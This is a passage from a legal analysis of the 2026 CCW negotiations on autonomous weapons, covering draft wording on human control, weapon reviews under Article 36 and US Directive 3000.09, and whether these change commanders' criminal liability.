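The evidence on the ban itself is indirect. The ban was paragraph 32 of the July draft. Hours before adoption, Turkey read out a list of paragraphs worded as "must" that included paragraph 32, according to the United Nations transcript. The numbering of later paragraphs had changed during the week, so the list is not conclusive. Neither the chair nor the delegations quoted the ban when they discussed the finished report. The uncertainty matters less for parties to AP I, because Article 51(4) applies to them either way.

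It is only partly clear who wanted the deletions. When the chair introduced a revised draft on the Thursday, he said that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacturing because it implied treaty language. He feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

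The wording changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had openly objected that some might read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The new order matters if a prosecutor relies on the phrase, because a commander could argue that software limits set at the factory were a form of control.

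Austria later complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The American delegation gave a different reason for one of the gaps, saying the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

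### Weapon reviews and the American directive

The gap over modified systems is serious for a brigade that has just installed a software update. Article 36 of AP I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The December draft repeats those words almost exactly, and would also have asked for another review after any change with a significant effect on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Without that addition, a state could argue that an updated munition is not a new weapon, although an update that changes how it recognises vehicles arguably makes it one.

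Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use. They may conclude that a munition is lawful on open ground but not in towns, and if the manual includes this, the commander has a warning. But Article 36 does not require the state to publish the review or send it to the commander, so a ministry could review a weapon carefully and comply with the article without telling him what the reviewers found.

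The United States is not a party to AP I, but its Defense Department reviews weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Weapons must undergo realistic testing to show that they "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

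These rules make foreseeability an engineering requirement and overlap with much of the experts' drafts. The directive also requires training so that commanders and operators understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

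The directive is an internal policy that the department can change without approval from Congress or other states, and it creates no war crime. It could still matter to an American officer charged with dereliction of duty, because prosecutors would have to identify a duty he neglected, and that duty might come from rules based on the directive.

### The November conference

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where supporters of a treaty had to retreat from their original timetable. In October seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, then proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year. On 21 November, a day after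 the conference was due to end, states agreed that the expert group would "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, in Jurist's words. The group is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The CCW works by consensus, so majority support for a treaty was not enough to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reported that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

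The two countries gave different reasons. The United States favoured voluntary norms and wanted more time for legal and technical work. In September it had suggested specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply IHL to these weapons. Russia argued that existing law applies fully and saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but would let each state decide the forms and methods of that control. If each army could decide what its commanders must be able to foresee, a court would have little basis for judging them.

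Austria, one of the seven countries, had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, though it would accept one that combined binding and political commitments. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the November compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result. It wanted negotiations to begin in 2027 on binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

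The ICRC and Russia are closer on foreseeability than their conclusions suggest. The ICRC told the expert group that the need to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects comes from existing IHL. If so, a treaty would mainly write the rule down and add detail about testing, training and limits. That detail would be useful because a commander can follow a limit on area and time more easily than a general principle. But the treaty would change less for a court that already applies AP I than either side's speeches imply.

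### Would any of this change the commander's criminal liability?

The December draft, the September report and the November mandate do not directly change command responsibility. Most of their provisions are instructions to states. The draft keeps individuals responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", which preserves any existing liability without adding to it. Turkey stated for the record that the September text creates no new obligations, and that even its "must" provisions bind each state only to the extent of its existing duties.

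Even a binding CCW protocol would not automatically make commanders responsible under Article 86(2) of AP I for their subordinates' violations of it. Article 86(2) concerns breaches "of the Conventions or of this Protocol", meaning the Geneva Conventions and AP I. Suppose an operator launches a munition in rain when nobody has tested it in rain. If this violates Article 51(4) of AP I as well as the new protocol, the commander who knowingly let him do it may be responsible as his superior, at least in disciplinary proceedings. If it violates only the new protocol, Article 86(2) does not apply.

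The drafters had a stronger model in Article 14 of the CCW's amended protocol on landmines, adopted in 1996. Article 14 requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and the December draft uses nearly the same phrase. But Article 14 also requires penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol, which the draft does not. Even adding that clause to the draft would not make the careful commander punishable, because he did not act wilfully.

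ICC judges could not convict anyone merely for using an unpredictable weapon unless states amended the Rome Statute. In 2017, states amended it to add war crimes for using blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, both of which CCW protocols had already banned. These amendments apply only to states that accept them. States could add an offence for autonomous weapons in the same way, but they would first need to agree on a ban and then decide what the user must have known.

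These drafts are more likely to change the evidence available to prosecutors. If armies adopt the testing and training in them, even voluntarily, prosecutors will more often be able to show what a commander had been told about his weapon and which limits he ignored. A non-binding framework could have the same effect as a treaty if armies followed it. If states signed a treaty but their armies did not follow it, commanders would be as uninformed as before. Under AP I, an uninformed commander is generally not liable, although his state might be in breach for failing to inform him.
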